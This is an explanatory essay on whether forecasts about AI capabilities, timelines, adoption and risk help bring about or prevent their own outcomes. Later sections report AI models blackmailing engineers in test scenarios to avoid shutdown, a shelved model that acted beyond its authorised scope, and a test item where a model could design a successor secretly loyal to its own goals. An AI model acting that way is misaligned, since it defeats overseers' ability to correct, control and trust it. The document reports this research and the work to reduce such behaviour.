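Nobody can measure the influence of a forecast about artificial intelligence by hiding it from half of the world, as a hospital can hide a model's warnings from half of its doctors and compare the results. Anyone judging that influence has to work from the earlier questions: what exactly the forecast predicts, who hears and believes it, what those people can change, and how long they have. The answers differ greatly between a forecast of next quarter's AI test scores and a forecast of the year in which AI systems take over AI research.

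### Forecasting a score

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to work that takes a person two hours, however quickly the model does it.

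In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it should be about 1.6 times as long after three months. Developers are best placed to make such a forecast fail or help it come true. They have a motive because customers and investors watch the chart, and they can train models on similar tasks, buy more computing power and choose when to release a model.

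AI developers have little time to respond to a short-term forecast of capabilities. A model that METR tests three months from now has probably been through most of its training already, on chips that its developer bought long before. When METR examined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the autumn of 2026, the company showed it results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A forecast published today can hardly change how capable such models are, but it could affect when they are released. A forecast about the best public model on 31 March therefore depends on its audience a little more than a forecast about the best model in existence.

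Measurement error threatens these short-range forecasts more than people's reactions do. In late November the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, which is more than the growth expected in three months. Forecasts of how fast the horizon will grow are therefore safer than forecasts of how long it will be.

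Even the growth rate may not carry over to longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises equally each time the human completion time is multiplied by the same factor. For AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

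Over two or three years, developers have time to react to a forecast. They could hire people to write thousands of tasks like METR's, then train models on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. METR designed its tasks to be checked automatically, so they suit this method. A forecast that METR's time horizon will keep doubling could make itself more likely to come true by drawing effort towards work that can be checked this way. However, coding tools earn a lot of money, so developers would have made much of that effort anyway.

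### Does aiming at a test change the ability or only the score?

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and METR's task set came close to that in 2026. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* extended METR's trend to a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The trend had predicted progress well, though a little too slowly. But from then on, nobody could have used those tasks to determine whether a model had reached 40 hours.

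METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities are "getting harder to measure" in the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anyone who bet in the spring on METR's figure for the end of the year would now need to know which set of tasks counts, because changing the tasks can change the figure substantially. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

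The January change also offers a rough test of whether developers had raised their models' scores without making the models more capable. If companies had taught their models METR's tasks, the newest models should have done worse on a set that included unfamiliar ones, but their estimates went up. This is weak evidence, because METR changed its testing software at the same time and the new tasks resembled the old. METR makes memorising difficult by keeping many tasks private, and it checks for *reward hacks*, in which a model exploits the scoring without doing the work. Neither precaution stops a developer from training for that style of task.

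Work that no program can score is more revealing. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied.

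So a long-range forecast of a score could fulfil itself while having little effect on the ability the score is meant to measure. There is still evidence that the ability is real. METR's study of Anthropic found that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR cautioned that this estimate, too, relies on an index of easily checked tasks and may be too high.

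### Forecasting a date

A timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach some milestone. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two such milestones. An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Companies will not face either choice in that form, so whoever judges the forecast has to estimate what a company would prefer, and people can disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

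The audience for such a forecast includes investors, engineers and governments, and they have months or years to act. People who believe that the date is near could respond in several ways:

| Reaction | Who can do it | Likely effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for more chips and data centres | investors, AI companies | earlier |
| Take a job at an AI company | researchers, engineers | earlier |
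| Cut corners to beat a rival | companies, governments | earlier |
| Call for rules that hold back the leader | companies that are behind | later |
| Pass laws that slow development | legislators | later |
| Agree to slow down together | companies, governments | later |

The fourth row comes from Kokotajlo, who wrote an unpublished scenario while working at OpenAI. In it, companies a few months behind the leader became interested in safety regulation. Rivalry could therefore also create political pressure for delay, though people usually expect it to speed up AI development.

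A simple model can show roughly how much these reactions could matter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define *uplift* as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

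If the forecast itself attracted enough money and talent to shorten the doubling time by a tenth, to 4.5 months, the automated coder would arrive about two months sooner. A six-month halt by every leading company would delay it by about six months. A few people who can stop the work therefore have more influence over the date than many people who can add resources to it, but a halt requires rivals to act together, while investors can act alone.

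Uncertainty about the model's inputs is larger than the effect of the extra money and talent. If the uplift in August was really 1.5, the same calculation gives 26 months, five months later than Kokotajlo's guess. If the automated coder arrives in March instead of May, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast hastened it or the uplift estimate was slightly wrong.

### *AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed

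*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the forecast that people most often accuse of fulfilling itself. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 with a Chinese rival close behind. When signs appear that OpenBrain's AI has goals of its own, a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the race continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

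*AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives its goal as predictive accuracy. Its writers also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a better future. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that a concrete story gives critics something specific to dispute, helps people who agree with it to set priorities, and reaches readers who would not finish an abstract argument. These aims are compatible, but forecasters who try to predict a catastrophe accurately and hope that readers will prevent it are hoping that their forecast will be self-defeating.

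The year in the title was also earlier than the authors' central estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication and that other team members had later ones. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Anyone influenced by the title alone would therefore have been responding to an earlier date than the authors expected.

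In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Over the same months, their own forecasts moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had enlarged the set of tasks it uses to measure AI progress.

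In August the group announced that all its dates now assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible. Its supplementary material had previously implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some authors were assuming none. The new dates are conditional forecasts, like a forecast of the wheat price if growers plant as usual. A pause imposed by governments would not make them wrong, because their condition would no longer hold.

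The condition protects the forecast only against delays that the forecast causes. A forecast that attracts investment can still bring its own date forward, because what is technically feasible in 2028 depends on how many chips companies buy in 2027. It would also be hard to judge whether the condition had held if one company stopped training for a few weeks while the others carried on.

The largest revision came in November, after METR published its study of Anthropic, for which it had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up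 due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 percent.

The 1.7 matches 2 to the power 0.8, the result if AI supplies 80 percent of a twofold speed-up on a multiplicative scale. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the two ends of METR's range, so the five-month lead is far from certain.

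### Has any forecast moved a date?

Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, argues that timelines shape what they predict. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she objects that *AI 2027* used its authors' credentials and a smooth story to make its outcome look inevitable, leaving readers with little idea of what they could do about it. Her example is venture capital, where excitement about a technology brings in money that then helps the technology win its market. She reports that *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and doesn't expect to have that much influence, but she thinks he underestimates it.

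Kokotajlo takes part of the charge seriously. In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction*, he said he worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* in pitches to investors and cite Chinese competition as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he argued that companies that want to go faster would find another justification if the scenario did not exist, and that staying silent would be like seeing a bus head for a cliff and telling no one in case the driver accelerates.

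His reply about other justifications implies that the outcome was overdetermined, as it was for the bank that would have failed within the month with or without the newspaper's forecast. His remark that many people at AI companies already expected something like *AI 2027*, and were too busy building it to write it down, gives this some support. The evidence on teachers and depositors suggested that forecasts matter least to people with good information of their own. If so, these companies learned little from the scenario, and it had more influence on legislators, journalists and the public, who are more likely to demand a slowdown than to speed up development. I think any effect it had was therefore more likely to slow AI development, though investors are an exception because they know less than the companies they fund.

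Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025, about six months after *AI 2027* came out, but it would be misleading to infer from the timing that the forecast caused the acceleration. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI tools, and is confident that it did not come from faster growth in computing power, the most obvious thing for excited investors to buy. People who think economics and computing power determine AI timelines can cite this finding, but it doesn't rule out that forecasts affected the computing power companies were already accumulating.

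Forecasts have certainly changed beliefs about AI timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes many people shortening their timelines after METR's report, and asks why they had needed it when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same pace. They probably distrusted companies with something to sell and trusted METR more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz adds that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial speed-up. This is good evidence that timeline forecasts need credibility to change people's views. But large readerships, quotations and revised opinions show only that a forecast was influential, and would look the same whether or not it made any milestone come sooner.

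Calls for delay have not visibly moved a date so far either. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's group wanted the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies would advance slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to pace its progress. METR's estimate of a doubled pace describes October, but a few weeks was hardly long enough for his appeal to affect it. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security improve. Mowshowitz still described collective action to limit progress as a possibility. If it happened partly because of these warnings, an unconditional forecast of 2027 would have helped to make itself false.

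### Dates that companies set for themselves

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research made this prediction testable. On its reading, such systems could almost fully automate AI research, the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and most remote white-collar jobs. The prediction fails if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood's author took Anthropic to mean a chance of about 50 percent and put his own estimate at 6 percent.

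That estimate dates from late 2025, and progress has since been faster than the trends he relied on, so 6 percent may now be too low. But in October 2026, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still advanced their research mainly by assisting them, not by working fully autonomously.

Unlike an economist forecasting wheat, Anthropic can help bring about what it forecasts. It can hire, buy chips and assign its best models to the problem, so its forecast date is partly a statement of what it intends to do. The date also appeared in policy recommendations to a government whose decisions could help or hinder the company. An outsider who quotes the date as an expert's view of where the technology is heading should allow for both facts.

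Individual leaders' dates have a similar problem. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that in October the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his expected date for AI that fully improves itself from 2028 to 2027. One reason was a new test of judgement in designing experiments and interpreting results, on which the best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat a baseline set by human experts. The test covers eight tasks and leaves out the choice of which problem to study. Clark may be reading the evidence correctly, but he helps run the company that produced it and can act on his conclusion.

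OpenAI's date is more openly a target. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, the company gave March 2028 as its aim for an automated AI researcher. Trying may not be enough, because OpenAI can commit staff and chips to the date but can't guarantee a discovery that nobody has made. Setting a date may still help, and the most important audience may be OpenAI's own employees, who could organise their work around it even if nobody outside the company believed it. A rival that did believe it might also speed up and reach the milestone first.

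A company that would otherwise miss its date could also lower the standard for an "automated researcher" and declare success on time. Fixing the resolution rule now and letting an outside evaluator decide would reduce that risk, but the evaluator would need the company's data. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records, but then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster.

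## How far forecasts of AI adoption and risk depend on their audience

A forecast of AI adoption, meaning how many people or organisations will use the technology, is largely a forecast of what its own readers will do. A firm with enough money can nearly always buy AI software once it decides to, whereas an AI company can't make a discovery arrive by setting a date for it. In October 2023 the consultancy Gartner, which sells advice to the managers who make these purchases, forecast that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026, up from less than 5 percent. A manager who reads that forecast has a new reason to buy AI too.

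It is hard to say whether Gartner's forecast came true, because that depends on what counts as use. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) judged some of the largest American companies against a rubric and found that adoption had more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, which puts it above 20 percent. Technology companies had adopted AI very aggressively, while the others were slow but speeding up. A company where one team has tried a single AI application would count towards Gartner's 80 percent but might not meet the rubric, so the two figures may differ mostly because of their definitions.

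### Do expectations change what people buy, whom they hire and what they study?

A randomised experiment among German tax advisers provides some of the best evidence. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, asked the advisers what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations computers could already do. They then showed a random selection of them a federal research institute's estimates, which were 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 for certified tax assistants, 62 for tax advisers and 57 for auditors. Almost all the advisers had guessed lower. Those who saw all four figures raised their own estimates by between 9 and 13 percentage points on average.

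The table compares the plans and expectations of the control group, who saw only their own guesses, with the effect of this change in beliefs.

| Advisers' plans and expectations | Control group | Effect of the new beliefs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan further training for staff | 76% | +5 |
| See automation as an opportunity | 72% | +5.4 |
| Expected change in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 |
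| Expected change in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | none detected |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | none detected |

The researchers also found no change in the firms' job advertisements. The advisers had good reasons to keep hiring clerks whose work a computer could do. In 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and advisers said that clients wanted personal explanations. Publishing a forecast that German tax firms would train more staff might therefore have made that slightly more likely, but forecasting that they would dismiss their clerks within three years would have had little or no effect on whether they did.

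The experiment is limited as evidence about forecasts because the institute's figures describe what computers can do now rather than what firms will do with them. The researchers used over 80,000 email addresses, but only 1,736 advisers remained in the final sample. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but advisers who answer a long survey may not be typical.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) compared groups of students at an elite college. In groups where the share who believed AI improved their grades was 10 percentage points higher, the share who used it was 6.2 points higher. The study could not determine whether students use AI because they expect better grades or expect better grades because they use it.

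Expectations seem to have less influence on bigger decisions. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey at several institutions, found that generative AI had minimal influence on whether high-school students chose to study computing. A student can easily try a chatbot and stop using it, but a degree takes years and depends on interests that a forecast is unlikely to change.

Forecasts of better AI can also delay adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait while the technology improves. In an invented example, a system costs 100 today and a credible forecast puts next year's price at 50. A firm that would gain 60 a year from the system should buy now, because waiting costs it 60 and saves only 50. A firm that would gain 40 should wait. If enough firms wait, the forecast of cheaper AI will make this year's adoption forecast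 too high. A pilot reduces the cost of waiting because the firm builds skills it can use with the later system.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His audience eventually included medical students, who could choose another specialty, and hospitals, which could cut training places.

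Neither group followed his advice in large numbers. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 (Gans, *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*) and 1,241 for 2026 (Synthesis Health, *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*, 2026). The share of places filled fell from 98.4 to 97.6 percent, but with more places available, about 20 more people started training.

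These figures can't show what would have happened if Hinton had said nothing, but surveys of students give some idea. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 9.6 percent of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty, and another 33.8 percent said it might. A later survey asked 401 Canadian medical students and residents about the choice they had made. Only 2.5 percent called AI "extremely influential", according to RT Medical, while 57 percent reported a slight or moderate influence. The surveys covered different people and asked different questions, but people often say they would reconsider a career and then carry on with it.

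Even if many students had believed Hinton, the number of radiologists might not have changed much. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage partly to a lack of federally funded training places, and reports record interest among medical students. When more people apply than there are places, an applicant who drops out makes room for someone else. The forecast would reduce the number of radiologists only if it discouraged so many students that places went unfilled.

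The direction of any effect depends on which forecast we take Hinton to have made. The number of students who choose radiology hardly affects whether AI reads scans better than radiologists. But a forecast that radiologists would soon have no work, like the economist's forecast of a wheat glut, would have helped to make itself false if students had avoided the specialty, because the remaining radiologists would have had even more work. A shortage of radiologists would also have given hospitals a stronger reason to buy AI, so a forecast that AI would spread quickly through radiology might have helped to make itself true.

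There was plenty of work for radiologists even without any such response. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising radiologists rose by only 12 percent between 2010 and 2025. The number per 100,000 people hardly changed, while an ageing population needed more scans. The jobs forecast was too early at best, but there is little sign that it failed because people believed it.

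### Warnings that lead to precautions

A warning about AI can defeat itself if it reaches people who can prevent the harm. The AI developer is often both forecaster and audience. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's tests. That finding implied a forecast that the model, if released, would sometimes act without authorisation.

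OpenAI had a motive to prevent this, and because the tests came before the release, it had time to do so by not releasing the model. Nobody outside the company had to hear or believe the forecast. An outsider who had predicted in August that GPT-6.1 Astra would cause a serious accident among the public by November would have been wrong, but that error would be weak evidence about whether the worry was justified. Withholding the model also did nothing to stop a competitor from releasing one with the same fault.

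Developers can also retrain a model, as Anthropic did after finding in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. A forecast that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail engineers in the test would have been false because of Anthropic's training, but a forecast that it would misbehave in unfamiliar situations could still have been true.

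In other experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on conversations in which the AI advises a user about an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material reduced misbehaviour on the tests as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the tests, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. A precaution that helps outside the test is more likely to reduce actual harm as well as misbehaviour on the test.

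### Estimates with and without a response

People often publish estimates of AI risk without stating what precautions they assume. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question did not tell respondents to assume that governments and companies would do nothing, so their answers presumably include whatever response they expected. One researcher might answer 5 percent because she thinks AI is not very dangerous, and another because he thinks it is very dangerous but expects people to control it in time. Only the second has a strong reason to change his answer if governments ignore warnings about AI.

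The wording of the question also matters. When the survey question was specifically about extinction or disempowerment due to humans losing control of AI, the median was 10 percent, even though AI could cause such an outcome in other ways too. Because a change in wording can double the answer, it would be hard to detect the effect of publishing the survey on the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) gives separate estimates for different AI capabilities and safeguards. Its experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent. The median was 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and 0.4 percent if governments also made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers put stronger safeguards on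 their models.

The last two figures are conditional forecasts, and publishing them hardly affects whether they are right. An unconditional forecast also needs the chance that people will take the precautions. If that chance is one in two and the AI capability has arrived, the risk is

0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.95%

Suppose legislators read the survey and the chance of precautions rises to 60 percent. The risk falls to 0.84 percent, so the forecast of 0.95 percent has made the epidemic slightly less likely. If the public is instead reassured by "less than 1 percent" and the chance of precautions falls to 40 percent, the risk rises to 1.06 percent.

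### When AI models learn from predictions about AI

Developers train language models on internet text, which includes predictions that AI will deceive people or seize power. A model is *misaligned* if it acts in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that text about misaligned AI makes models more likely to be misaligned. If the hypothesis is true, a prediction about AI can affect its own truth even if no human reads it.

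Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this hypothesis. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that define a model, on 550 billion tokens each. Only the text about AI differed:

- The first model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most text about AI. It flagged about 9 percent of the data.
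- For the third, they added invented documents in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chooses a misaligned action. These made up about 1 percent of the text.
- For the fourth, they added the same proportion of documents in which the AI chooses the aligned action.

The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, stories and film summaries. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is asked to design its successor. The model can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to follow the developers'.

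The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training. The researchers added documents about the scenarios in the first set of questions but wrote none for the second set.

| Text the model learned from | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
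| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, which disappeared on questions without matching documents. Adding stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new questions. The second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. But the blocklist removed neutral and hopeful discussion of AI along with the warnings, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from removing predictions of disaster.

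Developers normally continue training a model to make it helpful and safe, a stage called *post-training*. After this stage, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model with ordinary text. Even the model with misaligned examples did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train the behaviour away. However, some models that saw such examples only late in initial training stayed more misaligned.

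Choosing between two answers is also very different from acting in the world. The models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, and the researchers lacked the resources to train each one several times to see how much the results varied by chance. The post-training was simpler than that of leading companies.

Results from larger models are mixed. OpenAI trained models similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained them to reason about mathematics and code. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents still had the expected effect on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but it was smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones usually did about equally well. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ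 significantly from those of a model that had seen neither set. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the test doesn't show how the two would interact.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. They think the blackmail came from what the model learned before post-training, most likely from science fiction about AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

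The forum post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that Anthropic went beyond this evidence when it publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The model could have learned blackmail from stories about humans, or later training might have given it a weak drive for power. Adding many good stories could counteract either cause, so the remedy's success does not show which one was responsible. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is a more direct test because it removed text about AI, but it used much smaller models and no blackmail scenario of this kind.

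Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily override such documents. They trained models with up to about 110 billion parameters on invented documents about dispatchers of trading ships, who follow a charter in one version and maximise profit in another. They then took a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and trained it further on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation.

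Documents therefore seem to matter most where later training does little to shape the behavior in question. A small amount of suitable training may override the effect of predictions of misaligned AI, which is partly reassuring. But for the same reason, a developer can't rely on stories about well-behaved AI to protect a model from a few bad examples later.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made a similar argument before Tice and colleagues published their results. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that post-training shapes a model's values more than web text does, and that post-training will make up a growing share of training. But Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of early training increases with the size of the model and the amount of data. It is still an open question which effect is stronger in the largest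 models.

The group also called any one of its scenarios "a drop in the ocean". A 70,000-token scenario would be about 1/80,000 of the 5.5 billion tokens of documents that Tice and colleagues gave each model, although thousands of articles about a famous scenario would add to its weight. The group recommends that companies filter their training data instead of asking people to stop discussing the risk. Filtering leaves the warning available to people who might act on it, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment it lowered average scores on ability tests by only about one point out of 100.

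### Ranking the four types

No study has compared how far forecasts of AI capabilities, timelines, adoption and risk depend on their audience. The ranking below, from most to least dependent, is this reference's own inference. It assumes that the relevant people hear and believe the forecast.

| Type of forecast | Who must react | Whether they can | Time available | Likely direction | Degree of dependence |
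|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: harm from a particular model or technology | its developer, and for wider risks also competitors and governments | yes for one developer's model, but only together for wider risks | weeks before a release, years for wider risks | mostly self-defeating | high for one model, moderate for wider risks |
| Adoption: the share of firms or people using AI | firms, workers and students | yes, if they can afford it, though changing jobs or careers is harder | months for software, years for careers | self-fulfilling for purchases, self-defeating for job shortages | moderate |
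| Timeline: the date of a milestone | investors, developers and governments | partly, because money can't guarantee a discovery and a pause needs agreement | months to years | earlier through investment, later through a pause | low to moderate |
| Capability: the next test results | developers | hardly, because they have already trained most of the models | weeks to months | slightly self-fulfilling | low |

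Risk forecasts depend most on their audience because one company can sometimes prevent the predicted event. Adoption forecasts come second. Adopters have just as much control over their own choices, but there are many of them and they already know a good deal about their own costs. In the German experiment, a large change in belief altered training plans only a little and did not change hiring. Timeline forecasts come third because investment and pauses seem likely to shift the date of a milestone by months rather than determine whether it is ever reached.

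The *horizon*, or time until the outcome, can change which forecasts depend most on their audience. A forecast of AI capabilities in 2029 may depend on its audience more than a forecast of next month's software purchases, because developers have time to train models for the test, while most firms have already set their budgets. But a longer horizon does not always strengthen the effect. Over ten years, prices, new models and other people's forecasts also influence adoption, so any single forecast probably matters less.

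The effect of an audience on forecasts of AI adoption and risk depends mostly on the resolution rule, which defines what counts as the forecast coming true. Firms can fulfil a forecast that 80 percent of them will try AI by buying a few cheap subscriptions, but that wouldn't fulfil a forecast that they will rebuild their main operations around it. Similarly, a developer can far more easily train a model to pass one named safety test than prevent every kind of misbehaviour.

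Making a forecast conditional can remove much of its dependence on its audience. A forecast of the harm that GPT-6.1 Astra would do if OpenAI released it unchanged does not become false when OpenAI holds the model back. A forecast of AI adoption "if prices stay the same" still depends partly on its audience, because firms that believe it may buy sooner.

One could reasonably rank adoption forecasts as the most dependent on their audience. The high rating for risk relies on the case of developers who discover a danger in their own model, but many public risk forecasts concern catastrophes this century and reach people who can't prevent them alone. For example, there is no obvious single reader who could make the median survey answer of 5 percent false. Someone who thinks that investors respond strongly to predictions of imminent AI could also rank timelines above adoption, especially if the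 adoption forecast concerns hospitals or tax offices, where rules and staff shortages limit what managers can do.
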